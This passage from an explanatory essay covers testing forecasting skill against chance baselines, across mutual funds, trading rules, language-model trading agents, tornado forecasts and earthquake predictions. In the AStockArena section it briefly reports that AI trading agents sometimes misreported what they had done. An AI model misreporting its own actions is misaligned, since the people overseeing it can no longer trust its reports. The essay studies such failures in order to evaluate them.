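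Fama and French's method had the opposite problem and rarely detected real skill. Harvey and Liu gave 5% of the funds an information ratio of 0.75, which is a high level of skill. At the 10% level, the method detected this skill at most 15% of the time, only slightly more often than a test that passed one case in ten at random.

Funds with short histories are the cause. Each simulation draws the same months for all funds, so a fund with 23 months of real returns may get anywhere from 11 to about 42. Fama and French kept any fund that got at least eight. Estimating an alpha and four factor exposures from eight months leaves only three spare observations. Even with normally distributed returns, an unskilled fund with eight months would get a t-statistic above 5 about once in 130 tries, compared with a few times in a million for a fund with 60 months. These extreme values fill the top of the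 simulated ranking, and real funds can't beat them.

Harvey and Liu offer two fixes. The first uses only funds with at least 60 months of returns. This raised the power for the single best fund from 5.6% to 22.4%, but it brings back the bias toward surviving funds. The second keeps funds with as few as 12 months of returns but drops a fund from any simulation in which its t-statistic falls far outside the range produced by its full history. This removed about 15 of 2,876 funds per simulation and restored the correct error rate. With these fixes, the evidence for skill falls somewhere between the findings of the two original papers.

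Fama and French's test has trouble detecting skill, which weakens its evidence against the existence of a few managers skilled enough to cover their costs. But low power alone doesn't explain why the median fund did worse than luck would produce in all but four of 10,000 simulations.

A stricter bar passes fewer unskilled managers but misses more skilled ones, so the right bar depends on which mistake is worse. *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (2020) proposes setting the bar by how many missed managers are acceptable for each false discovery. An investor who can buy a cheap index fund instead loses little by overlooking a good manager, and so may prefer a high bar.

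### Estimating how many winners were lucky

In the earlier example of 1,000 forecasters, the share of good records due to luck depended on how common skill was. That can't be judged from a single record, but it can be estimated from thousands. *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) estimated how common skill was among 2,076 US stock funds from 1975 to 2006.

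Their method relies on the fact that the p-values of unskilled forecasters spread evenly between 0 and 1. The p-values of funds with a truly positive or negative alpha should be close to 0 in a two-sided test, which looks for both. Nearly all the p-values above some cutoff, say 0.6, should then belong to funds whose true alpha is zero. If 30% of all funds are above 0.6, and this range holds 40% of the zero-alpha funds, there must be 30/0.4 = 75% of such funds in total. In general, for a cutoff $\lambda$,

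$$\text{share of zero-alpha funds} = \frac{\text{share of funds with } p>\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

The estimate then gives the share of funds that are lucky winners. In an example that Barras and colleagues based on their own estimates, 5.6% of funds have a t-statistic above 1.65. Zero-alpha funds are 75% of the total and pass that threshold 5% of the time, so lucky winners make up 0.75 × 5% = 3.75% of all funds. This leaves 1.85% with real skill, which means about two-thirds of the apparent winners were lucky. Statisticians call this share the false discovery rate.

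For the full sample, the method estimated that 75.4% of funds had zero alpha after costs, 24.0% had negative alpha and 0.6% had positive alpha, a share not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimated share of skilled funds was 14.4% in early 1990. Before expenses, 9.6% of funds in the full sample had positive alpha, so fees apparently absorbed nearly all the gains from good stock picking.

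The method's weak point is its assumption that skilled funds have p-values close to 0. If a fund has a true alpha of 2% a year and 15 years of returns, the standard error of its alpha is about 2%, so its t-statistic averages about 1. Its p-value is above 0.6 about 25% of the time, compared with 40% for a zero-alpha fund, so the method counts it as roughly 63% of a zero-alpha fund. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou found a similar figure, 65%, in their simulations.

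They also point out that the results before and after expenses are inconsistent. Expenses average about 1% a year, so if three quarters of funds have an alpha of exactly zero after expenses, at least three quarters should have a positive alpha before expenses. The method finds a positive alpha before expenses in only about one fund in ten.

In a 2020 reply, Barras and colleagues extended the data to 2018 and found that the method would misclassify 32% of funds with a true alpha of 2%, instead of 65%. Both sides recommend checking how the method behaves on data like one's own, especially when the sample is small. The 0.6% figure is good evidence that few funds had large alphas after costs between 1975 and 2006, but it does not show how many had small ones.

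### Funds against random portfolios

All these tests depend on a factor model to define zero alpha. Random portfolios avoid this because the returns from random trading directly give the spread expected from managers without skill. Stein considered the lack of such a spread the biggest problem in testing funds. Random portfolios still need a correction for selection. If 20 unskilled funds are judged independently at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, so the best of Stein's 20 funds needs to be compared with the best of 20 randomly traded ones.

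Vermorken, Gendebien and colleagues, in *Skilled monkey or unlucky manager?*, avoided the problem by not selecting the best record. They compared the chance that a managed US stock fund beats the index with the chance that a random portfolio does, and found that the managed funds' chance was no higher. According to Sanders (2014), a digest with the same title, they drew 10,000 portfolios of 3, 30 or 100 stocks from the S&P 500 for the years 1991 to 2011, weighted the stocks randomly and replaced all of them every year.

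Sanders notes that the study did not adjust returns for risk and that managers may choose stocks outside the S&P 500 and hold them for longer or shorter than a year. The period also includes 2009, when nearly every equal-weighted random portfolio beat the index, so the random portfolios may have benefited from their tilt toward smaller companies. Comparing whole groups also can't show which individual managers are skilled. If a tenth of managers beat the index 80% of the time, another tenth 20% of the time and the rest half the time, the group's average is 50%, the same as coin flips would give.

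### Trading rules found by search

A computer search can produce far more candidates than any list of managers. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the performance of technical trading rules in the Chinese market*, tested 7,846 rules that turn past prices or trading volume into buy or sell signals. About 390 of them would pass a 5% test by luck. Dividing the threshold by 7,846 would be too harsh, because many rules are nearly the same, such as those using a 20-day average and a 25-day average.

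Halbert White, one of Kosowski's co-authors, developed the reality check for this situation. It is a best-of-$N$ baseline for strategies. The tester calculates each rule's daily gain over a benchmark and finds the highest average. The tester then subtracts each rule's own average from its daily gains, so that no rule has an advantage, and draws blocks of consecutive days at random, using the same days for every rule. The highest average in each draw is an example of what the best of 7,846 worthless rules can achieve by luck. The p-value is the share of draws in which that average exceeds the highest average in the original data.

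Adding many terrible rules can make this test miss a good one. After the subtraction, a rule that loses money every year has the same average as the others and may have the highest gain in some of the draws by luck. A later version, the superior predictive ability test, keeps the poor averages of clearly bad rules and divides each rule's gain by its standard error so that volatile rules don't dominate.

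Wang and colleagues used this later version and found that the best rules made significant profits on the Shanghai composite index from 1992 to 2013, but not on an index of 300 large Chinese stocks from 2005 to 2013. When they split the Shanghai data into periods that short, the Shanghai results also weakened sharply. Part of the drop may come from lower statistical power, since the shorter periods had about 2,000 trading days instead of more than 5,000. The benchmark was staying out of the market, which favors any rule that is usually invested when prices rise, and correcting for the number of rules does not remove that advantage.

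They also cite an earlier study of the same 7,846 rules on US indexes, in which the best rule beat the benchmark in the original data but not in later data. The simplest protection is to test the winner on data not used in the search. This works only once, because a tester who resumes the search after a failure is using the new data for selection too.

### Records missing from the count

Every correction in this section requires the true number of records. Fund companies often start several funds privately with their own money and open only the successful ones to the public, with the private years included in the record. If a company runs ten unskilled funds for three years, each with unexplained returns that have a standard deviation of 7.7% a year, the best of the ten will have a measured alpha of about 7% a year on average. An outsider who sees one fund with a three-year record cannot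 know about the other nine.

Fama and French reduced this bias by counting a fund's returns only after it reached $5 million in assets. As a check, they used the dates on which funds received a public ticker symbol, and this hardly changed the results for 1999 to 2006. The older data had a larger gap, because about 15% of funds before 1984 reported only annual returns, and these funds earned 5.29% a year less than those that reported monthly. A study that needs monthly returns unintentionally leaves them out.

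The count should include funds and publications that have closed. In 1944, Cowles discounted his best forecaster's record because it was the best of 11, but the original list had 24 names, and those that shut down also had a chance to get lucky. If an unskilled forecaster would match a record 1% of the time, one or more of 11 such forecasters would match it about 10% of the time, and one or more of 24 about 21% of the time.

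Deleted calls are harder to detect because they are missing from the record being tested. Suppose a tipster makes forty calls, gets twenty right and quietly removes ten of the wrong ones. The remaining record is twenty out of thirty, which a coin-flipper would match or beat only 4.9% of the time. A random baseline built on the thirty surviving dates would also make the tipster look skilled. The deletions would show only in a copy of the calls that the tipster can't edit, such as one saved by a subscriber or timestamped by a third party.

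Even a complete record can mislead someone who sees only one of many. Suppose a swindler writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. Each week after that, the swindler writes only to those who got the right forecast and splits them again. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct forecasts in a row, all dated in advance, with none missing. That record has a p-value of 1 in 1,024, even though the swindler has no forecasting skill. A service that runs dozens of model portfolios and advertises the best one produces a milder version of the same effect, whether or not it intends to deceive.

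When the number of records is undisclosed, a tester can calculate how many would make the advertised one unremarkable. If the advertised record has a p-value of 0.001, 52 unskilled records give a more than 5% chance that at least one does as well, and about 700 raise that chance above 50%. An investment company could easily have tried 52 strategies, but someone who has published one list of calls for twenty years probably has not.

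## Do AI trading agents choose better than chance?

An AI trading agent is software that lets a large language model choose trades. It regularly shows the model recent prices, technical indicators and headlines, and sends the model's orders to a broker or, in a test, to a simulator. Developers usually judge an agent by its return over a few months of past prices, and many report that their agents beat the market.

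A single return from an AI trading agent is weak evidence of skill, because language models generate their answers partly at random and the same agent can make different trades over the same days. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, two runs that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If returns follow a bell curve, a single run's return has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Detecting a 3-point difference between two models' true average returns, with 80% power in a one-sided 5% test, would take about 29 runs of each model. If six equally good models ran once each, the best would finish about 12 points ahead of the worst on average by luck alone. The best and worst of the study's six models were 8.7 points apart in 2026, although some of their figures are averages of several runs.

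### Ninety-one runs against random stocks

The study's benchmark, rta-bench-1, replays three periods of the US stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market from January to 11 November 2026. In 91 runs, six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta chose among the stocks of 56 large companies. An agent could place orders after the close of every fifth trading day, and the simulator filled them at the next morning's opening price, with trading costs. Each agent could hold up to ten stocks and could not bet against any.

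Each agent saw only headlines published before the market close at which it made its decision. Many simulations match headlines to prices by calendar date, so an agent that trades at four o'clock may already have seen the evening's news. In 2026, a simple rule that bought after good earnings news and bet against companies after bad news earned 0.32% per trade with this error. With correct timing and trades at the next opening price, it lost 0.07% per trade. Comparing an agent with a random baseline would not reveal the timing error, because a random strategy ignores the news.

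The study compared each run with two random baselines:

- For decisions, it replaced the stock in every purchase and sale with a random one from the same sector on the same day, 1,000 times. The score was the average five-day return relative to the index, with the sign reversed for sales.
- For portfolios, it kept the daily weights and replaced each holding with a random stock from the same sector, 200 times. The score was the portfolio's return.

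Without skill, the runs would rank on average at the 50th percentile of their random versions. On average, their decisions ranked at the 54th percentile and their portfolios at the 48th. If the 91 runs were independent, the standard error of each average would be 3 points, so luck could easily explain both figures. When the replacements could come from any sector, the portfolios ranked at the 55th percentile. The study takes this as a sign that the agents' choice of sectors helped a little, but 55 is less than two standard errors from 50.

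For decisions, seven of the 91 runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, while chance alone would put about 4.6 in each tail. Viewed alone, each of the top seven passes a 5% test. But if the runs were independent, chance would put seven or more in the top tail 17% of the time, and 13 or more in the two tails combined 12% of the time. The study describes this spread as wider than chance gives, but the excess is small. Runs of the same model over the same dates also tend to do well or badly together, which makes it more likely that chance would put this many runs in the tails.

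No run had a significant alpha after adjustment for four factors. However, a single run's alpha had a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so a run would have needed an alpha of about 14% to be significant. The average alpha over all runs, which is a more precise estimate, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

The study's results are still consistent with a small amount of skill. Over 9,101 purchases and sales, the average five-day score was −0.10%, with a 95% interval from −0.30% to 0.09%. An average score of 0.09% would be worth about 4.5% a year, before costs, to an agent that replaced its whole portfolio every week.

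All five actively trading models preferred stocks with positive news, but a stock's news score had a correlation of only 0.004 with its return over the next five days. Another test randomized the agents' information instead of their choices, by giving two of the models other companies' headlines with the names changed to match. Returns fell by 2.2 points on average, with an interval from −5.3 to +1.1, so the agents may have gained nothing from reading about the right company.

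Neither baseline tests timing, because both keep the agents' dates and the portfolio baseline also keeps their share of money in stocks. In 2020 the agents' timing was poor. On average they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. But all the runs went through the same crash, so this is only one example of their timing.

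### What the models remember

A language model's training data may cover the period it is trading. The training data for all six models extended past 2022, so it could have included the outcomes of the first two periods. To test this, the study asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any market data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its training data ended.

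A random strategy has no such memory, so an agent that used its memory would rank high against a random baseline and look skilled. Memory could only have helped the agents in this study, which makes their ordinary results more convincing. It seems to have helped them little. In 43 pairs of runs, agents that saw real names and dates earned 1.3 points more than agents that saw codes, mainly because they held more stock.

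Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, found clearer effects of memory on behaviour. They gave a model only prices and trading volumes for Chinese stocks. When it could see the real stock codes, it justified one purchase by calling the company a "liquor leader" and another by citing a price jump on a particular October day, which was not in its data. With the codes and dates hidden, it discussed only price trends and volatility. To check that hiding them prevented recognition, they asked ten models to identify the stocks. The best model included the right company in its five guesses 10.2% of the time, and no model got both the company and the date, to within seven trading days, in more than 1.5% of attempts.

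### Stronger models

The models in rta-bench-1 were mostly small or mid-size, so its results may not apply to the strongest ones. Zhu and colleagues tested ten larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on an index of 300 large Chinese companies from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden. Five of the ten beat the index, which gained 36.9%, and the best gained 85.3%. But after subtracting the returns that came from the general market and from styles such as momentum, they found that nine of the ten had lost money through their choice of stocks. The tenth, Claude Opus 4.7, gained 0.2 points, and the worst model lost 77.8 points.

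The four worst stock pickers also traded the most. Their annual turnover was 73 to 101 times the portfolio's value, compared with 44 times or less for the other six. Frequent trading may explain part of their losses. Comparing them with random strategies that had the same turnover would show how much, but Zhu and colleagues did not run any.

*MemTrial* (2026) separated the effect of trading costs from the effect of the agents' choices. On one of its benchmarks, language-model agents trailed an equal-weighted portfolio of all the assets by 0.33 to 0.42 percentage points a month, and by 0.17 to 0.27 points with trading costs set to zero. Such a portfolio earns what random picks earn on average, so these agents did worse than the average random strategy. Comparing them with that average alone does not show whether the shortfall is larger than luck would produce.

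The most favourable results come from some of the strongest models. In *Investor's Last Exam*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had AI systems forecast company results between March and August 2026. The trading rule was to buy a stock before the announcement and sell it afterwards if the system's forecast was above what analysts expected, and to bet against the stock if the forecast was below. Trading on GPT-6 Astra's forecasts earned 7.18%, and trading on Claude Opus 5.5's earned 6.39%. All ten systems in the comparison did better than buying every time, which earned 1.18%.

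The comparison covers only 13 announcements by 11 companies, and all ten systems forecast the same ones, so a few surprising results could have helped them all at once. Betting against every stock lost 2.27%, so someone who tossed a coin each time would have lost about half a percent on average. A tester could find how often coin tosses would have earned 7% by using each stock's price move to calculate the return for all 8,192 ways to assign "buy" or "bet against" to the 13 announcements. Jiang and colleagues also warn that the models may have memorised some of the outcomes during training.

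### Removing trades at random

*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used a random baseline to judge a filter instead of an agent. Thirteen models each managed a simulated account of ten Chinese stocks from March to June 2026, making three decisions a day. Reviewers checked the trades for three kinds of problem: the agent misreported what it had done, misused or ignored important evidence in its reasoning, or misjudged its account or contradicted its earlier reasoning. They found at least one problem, or could not rule one out, at 73% of the decision points where an agent traded.

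Liu and colleagues next replayed each account without the trades flagged for weak evidence. The average return of the 12 models that traded rose from 3.95% to 12.81%. On its own, this suggests that checking an agent's evidence is a good way to find its bad trades.

But the filter removed 849 trades, well over half of the total, and trading less could have raised returns regardless of the agents' reasons. To test this, Liu and colleagues removed random trades from each account 1,000 times, each time matching the number of purchases and sales that the filter had removed.

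| Reason for removal | Trades removed | Gain from the filter (points) | Average gain from random removal (points) | Middle 95% of random removals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report did not match actions | 132 | +3.65 | +1.78 | −1.37 to +5.39 |
| Weak evidence | 849 | +8.86 | +5.32 | −0.08 to +11.26 |
| Account errors or inconsistent reasoning | 225 | +6.11 | +4.09 | +0.12 to +8.32 |
| Any of these | 948 | +7.65 | +4.89 | −0.89 to +11.11 |

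Random removal produced 60% of the gain from the evidence filter. All four filters did better than the average random removal, but none of their gains fell outside the range that random removal produced. If the random gains follow a bell curve, about one random removal in nine would have matched the evidence filter.

Part of the reason may be that the evidence filter removed 563 sales and only 286 purchases, so the accounts kept their stocks for longer. This can have a large effect, as in an additional test of GPT-6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, where removing 41 trades, 28 of them sales, raised the return from 4.85% to 38.28%. When Liu and colleagues removed only the 36 trades with confirmed errors, the return rose by 23.9 percentage points. One chip company, Montage Technology, contributed 28.5 points, more than the entire gain. They did not report random removals for this account. The ranges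 in the table don't apply to it either, because they are for averages over 12 accounts, which vary much less than a single account.

The evidence filter did better on risk, improving the Calmar ratio (annual return divided by the largest fall from a peak) by more than nearly all random removals did. The result stayed significant at the 5% level after correction for the number of comparisons. This justifies testing the filter on new trades, since Liu and colleagues developed and evaluated it on the same ones. Each model also ran only once, and a real agent would have changed its later decisions if a filter had blocked its earlier ones.

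### Live contests

A live contest prevents look-ahead bias and memory of the test period because the agents trade before the outcomes are known. The drawback is that organisers cannot test a later model live on the same days.

In *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), 21 models managed portfolios of 15 US stocks and cash for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. Their returns ranged from 1.78% to 6.25%, a gap of about 4.5 percentage points. If the 15 stocks' returns over that period had a standard deviation of 10 points, 21 portfolios that each held ten of the stocks, chosen at random and in equal amounts, would typically have a gap of about 7 points between the best and worst. That is wider than the gap between the models, so luck could have produced the whole ranking.

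Yu and colleagues tested whether the agents were guessing at random by delaying the agents' decisions. They recalculated each return as if the agent had held the portfolio it chose some days earlier. Because longer delays lowered returns, they concluded that the agents were not guessing, though for stocks a two-day delay slightly raised returns. By the published formula, a delay also drops days from both ends of the contest, so the return for a 16-day delay covers only 18 of the 50 days. Every agent made money on stocks, so a shorter period would usually mean a lower return even if the agents had chosen at random.

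In another live contest, *NextFund* (2026), eight models traded US stocks over two quarters. Kimi K2.6 lost the least in the first quarter, and Qwen3.5-Flash gained the most in the second. If all eight were equally good, the leader would change seven times in eight, so this change is unsurprising.

A random trader is a poor baseline if it trades much less than the agents it is compared with. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) tested agents on past data from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Its random agent lost $5.13, while an agent using a small OpenAI model lost $110.62. The language-model agent lost more in total because it traded 2,077 contracts, compared with 83 for the random agent. It lost about 5.3 cents per contract, slightly less than the random agent's 6.2 cents.

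In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran four agent designs, each with five language models, on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025. They concluded that agents consistently outperform buying and holding, but on Tesla, buying and holding gained 46.88%, more than any agent. One design produced identical returns with all five models, so its five entries count as only one result.

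In this contest, a buy signal earned the asset's return for the day and a sell signal earned the opposite. If 20 people had tossed a coin every day to decide whether to buy or sell Tesla, they would have gained nothing on average, but the luckiest would typically have gained about a third. A better random baseline would shuffle each agent's own signals among the days, in blocks to preserve long runs of the same signal. This keeps the agent's proportion of buy and sell signals and tests only its timing. The organisers could then compare the best agent with the best of the shuffled records, counting identical entries once.

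## What have weather and earthquake forecasters learned about random baselines?

Weather forecasters were arguing about random baselines in 1884, almost fifty years before Cowles drew his cards. That July, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment. From March to May he had stated, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured a tornado. The meteorologist Allan Murphy pools the results in one table in *The Finley Affair* (1996).

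| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right in 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 cases, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right in 2,752 cases, or 98.2%.

By contrast, Finley did far better than a random baseline. If his 100 tornado forecasts had fallen at random among the 2,803 cases, each would have had a 1.8% chance of coinciding with a tornado, so they would have averaged fewer than two hits, against his 28. Matching the number of tornado forecasts he made in each month and forecast period lowers this average only from 1.82 hits to 1.76. Any knowledge he had of which districts get the most tornadoes can't explain his record either. Even if all 51 tornadoes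 had struck just three of the 18 districts, and he had forecast tornadoes only there, random forecasts in those districts would have averaged about 11 hits.

### Skill scores

A skill score measures how far a forecaster has moved from a baseline toward perfection. If $C$ is the number of correct forecasts, $C_{\text{ref}}$ the number that the baseline gets right and $n$ the total, then

$$\text{skill score} = \frac{C - C_{\text{ref}}}{n - C_{\text{ref}}}.$$

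A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative score is worse. With random forecasts as the baseline, this is the Heidke skill score. Random forecasts that include 100 tornado calls would get 1.8 tornadoes and 2,653.8 quiet cases right on average, for a total of 2,655.6. Finley's score is therefore

$$\frac{2{,}708 - 2{,}655.6}{2{,}803 - 2{,}655.6} = 0.355.$$

CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, describes this as a 36% improvement over chance. More exactly, Finley's accuracy was only 1.9 percentage points higher than that of the random forecasts, which is 36% of the gap between random and perfect accuracy. If the baseline is never forecasting a tornado, the same formula gives −44/51, or −0.86.

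Finley made more mistakes in total than someone who never forecast a tornado would have, but his warnings matched the times and places of tornadoes more often than random warnings would have. Which comparison matters more depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Finley made 72 false alarms and missed 23 tornadoes, while someone who gave no warnings would have missed all 51. His forecasts were therefore better if a missed tornado does more than 72/28, or about 2.6, times as much harm as a false alarm. Murphy describes an 1890 paper by Nichols that made the same point, arguing that the more valuable a correct warning is compared with the harm of a false one, the lower the probability needed to justify it.

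The size of a skill score also depends on the formula. Gilbert's own correction for chance gives Finley 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast (54.9%) and subtracted the share of cases without a tornado in which Finley forecast one (2.6%), which gives 0.523. Both scores, like Heidke's, are zero for random forecasts.

Heidke proposed his score in 1926, but the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had derived it in 1888 while criticising Finley, and had no faith in it. He thought that averages of such different kinds of forecast were worthless, and that correcting them for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

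### Climatology and persistence

A useful weather forecast must do more than beat random guesses, because the public already has better free alternatives. Murphy quotes H. H. Clayton's 1889 argument that people ought to know the climate where they live, so a forecast has value only if it does better than well-known facts about that climate. This baseline is called climatology, and the other standard one is persistence.

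Suppose it rains on 30% of all days and on 60% of days that follow a rainy day. If only today's weather affects tomorrow's, about 83% of days that follow a dry day must also be dry. The table shows how often three simple rules would be right.

| Rule | Tomorrow | Day after tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random, saying "rain" 30% of the time | 58% | 58% |
| Climatology: always say "dry" | 70% | 70% |
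| Persistence: say the same as today | 76% | 66% |

A forecaster who was right 72% of the time over a year about whether it would rain the next day would beat practically every random guesser, but would do worse than someone who always predicted that today's weather would continue. This method, called persistence, has an advantage over random guessing because wet days come in runs. Persistence is harder to beat than climatology, which predicts from long-term averages, when forecasting one day ahead, but climatology is harder to beat at two days.

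Weather services now use both climatology and persistence as baselines. The US National Hurricane Center judges its forecasts of storm tracks against CLIPER, a statistical model named after the two. CLIPER uses a storm's position and motion, along with the paths of past storms, to predict where it will go. A forecast has skill only if its error is smaller than CLIPER's.

Random chance remains a common baseline for long-range outlooks, where today's weather is little help. The US Climate Prediction Center applies Heidke's formula to outlooks with three categories, such as temperatures below, near or above normal. The center defines the categories so that each was equally common over a past reference period, so random guesses should get a third right. Climate change makes this baseline easier to beat. If above-normal temperatures now occur half the time, someone who always forecasts them will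 score 0.25 without any skill.

### The VAN predictions

In the 1990s seismologists disagreed about how to simulate chance when they tested a series of earthquake predictions in Greece. Since 1981, three physicists at the University of Athens, Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos, had reported electric signals that preceded earthquakes. Their method, named VAN after their initials, produced 32 predictions between January 1987 and November 1989, each with a place and nearly all with a magnitude. Greece has so many earthquakes that some of these predictions were bound to succeed by luck. There are two ways to estimate how many:

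- Keep the predictions and randomise the earthquakes. The tester might shuffle the dates of the real earthquakes many times, leaving their places and magnitudes unchanged, and count how many fall within the predictions each time.
- Keep the earthquakes and randomise the predictions. The tester issues imaginary predictions by chance and counts how many real earthquakes they catch.

Stock market tests nearly always keep the real returns and randomise the picks. In seismology, it was common to keep the predictions and randomise the earthquakes instead.

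Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, used the first approach on 28 of the VAN predictions. A prediction counted as correct if an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more occurred within 100 km, within 11 or 22 days depending on the type of signal, and within 0.7 of the predicted magnitude. Of 36 eligible earthquakes, seven matched a prediction. Kagan shuffled the earthquake dates a million times. On average, 3.26 earthquakes matched, and seven or more matched in 3.6% of shuffles, so the VAN result was significant at the 5% level.

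Kagan doubted this result because VAN's rules had at least six settings that its developers could have adjusted after seeing the data, and because earthquakes cluster. A large earthquake nearly always triggers smaller aftershocks nearby, and occasionally a larger earthquake. Four of VAN's seven successes were earthquakes within about 20 km of one another between 18 May and 6 June 1988. The prediction that matched the last two came on 30 May, after the first two had happened. Shuffling the dates scatters such a cluster over three years, so the simulated earthquakes are much harder to predict than the real ones.

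To measure the effect, Kagan removed aftershocks and foreshocks from the list, along with predictions that came within 11 days of the previous prediction. The result depended on how long after an earthquake he counted the next one as part of the same cluster. He then tested a rule that needs no electric signals and declares an alarm after every earthquake of magnitude 5 or more. The alarm's area and duration grow with the magnitude.

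| Test | Earthquakes predicted | Average after shuffling dates | Chance of doing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAN, all earthquakes | 7 | 3.26 | 3.6% |
| VAN, clusters removed with a short time window | 6 | 2.5 | 3.3% |
| VAN, clusters removed with a window 4.6 times as long | 3 | 2.1 | 35% |
| An alarm after every earthquake | 7 | 2.20 | 0.4% |

The rule predicted as many earthquakes as VAN and did better in the test. It had some advantages, because Kagan tuned two of its settings on the same data and it issued 46 alarms to VAN's 28. But its alarms covered less space and time in total, so the shuffled earthquakes matched fewer of them.

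### What counts as a success

Other tests of the same predictions gave widely different results, partly because the testers disagreed about what counted as a correct prediction. Mulargia and Gasperini (1992), in *Evaluating the statistical validity beyond chance of 'VAN' earthquake precursors*, tried the various definitions that VAN's developers had mentioned. Under the strictest, none of the 29 predictions was correct, and under the loosest, 28 were. The loosest definition accepted any earthquake of suitable size within 120 km and 22 days, and Greece had about 11 such earthquakes every 22 days. Chance could explain the results under every definition. In an earlier study, Mulargia and Gasperini issued 24 predictions at random times, all for magnitude 5 at the average location of Greek earthquakes since 1900, and these did better than VAN's.

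Mulargia and Gasperini also found that VAN predictions followed earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more too often to be a coincidence. One would expect this if recent earthquakes partly influenced the predictions, whether or not the physicists intended it.

Aceves, Park and Strauss (1996), in *Statistical evaluation of the VAN Method using the historic earthquake catalog*, reached the opposite conclusion. They drew their random baseline from the places and magnitudes of Greek earthquakes between 1960 and 1985. VAN's success rate was 67.9%, while the random samples averaged 37.2%, and fewer than 0.06% of them did as well as VAN. One method of removing aftershocks made little difference, but another lowered VAN's success rate to 48.0% and raised the p-value to about 8%. Their definition of success must have been much looser than Kagan's, which credited only five of the 28 predictions.

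VAN's defenders denied that they had adjusted the rules afterwards. Answering the statistician Philip Stark in *Reply to “A few considerations for ascribing statistical significance to earthquake predictions”* (1996), Varotsos and Lazaridou said they had published the limits a year before the test period and had later extended the time limit for only two of 25 successes. They welcomed the Aceves study in *Reply to “Statistical evaluation of the VAN Method”* (1996).

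Rhoades and Evison (1996), in *The VAN earthquake predictions*, judged the evidence inconclusive because testers had to decide subjectively what VAN claimed. They thought objective tests would need new data and could not begin until both the method and the null hypothesis were fully defined. This seems right, because with the existing data a supporter and a critic could each choose reasonable definitions and get the answer they expected.

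### A trivial rule that passes the test

Stark's objection applies beyond VAN. In *Testing earthquake predictions*, Luen and Stark (2008) argue that keeping the predictions fixed while randomising the earthquakes makes no sense, because predictions usually depend on past earthquakes. A forecaster who reacts to earthquakes would not have issued the next prediction if the earthquake that prompted it had not happened, but the simulation moves that earthquake and leaves the prediction where it was.

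Luen and Stark demonstrated the problem with a worldwide version of the trivial rule. After every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, it predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 km. They did not count an earthquake as predicted if a larger one had struck nearby in the previous 21 days, so the rule got no credit for ordinary aftershocks. The rule predicted 85 of the 2,013 earthquakes of this size from 2000 to 2004. Luen and Stark then shuffled the dates 1,000 times, and the highest number of successes in any shuffle was 48. The p-value is therefore about 0.001, although the rule uses only the fact that earthquakes cluster and missed about 96% of them.

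Reissuing the predictions for each shuffled list would not solve the problem, because the shuffled earthquakes would still not cluster. Kagan's results show that removing the clusters first is unreliable. Luen's Berkeley thesis, *Earthquake prediction*, adds that the remaining earthquakes still do not behave like events at random times, although many tests assume they do.

Luen and Stark recommend keeping the real earthquakes, including their clusters, and comparing the forecaster with a simple rule on the same list. They liken this rule to persistence in weather forecasting. They also dismiss random predictions that ignore past earthquakes as a straw man. That is a fair criticism of Mulargia and Gasperini's 24 random predictions, although VAN did worse than even those.

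A simple rule gives only one result, but Stark had suggested a random version that gives a distribution of results. After each large earthquake, the tester tosses a biased coin and predicts another earthquake only if it lands heads. Repeating this thousands of times produces a random baseline that accounts for clustering. The tester can set the bias so that the random strategies issue about as many alarms as the forecaster, and should also match the area and duration of the alarms. Varotsos and Lazaridou agreed with Stark that it is better not to assume a probability distribution for earthquakes.

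This baseline can be unfair to a forecaster who predicts the first earthquake in a cluster. That is much harder and more useful than predicting the second, but a simple count credits both equally. A tester can add a second score that counts only earthquakes with no other large one nearby in the previous weeks. The trivial rule would score zero on it, and any success beyond random predictions would be more impressive.

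Clustered earthquakes also provide less evidence for testing forecasts than their number suggests, just as stock picks made together count as fewer independent picks.

### Alarms on a map

Earthquakes are also far more common in some places than in others, so a good baseline has to account for location. Seismologists often test alarms with a Molchan diagram, which plots the share of earthquakes missed, $\nu$, against the share of space and time covered, $\tau$. Issuing no alarms gives $\nu = 1$ and $\tau = 0$, and constant alarms everywhere give $\nu = 0$ and $\tau = 1$. Random alarms should lie on the diagonal between these points, where $\nu + \tau = 1$.

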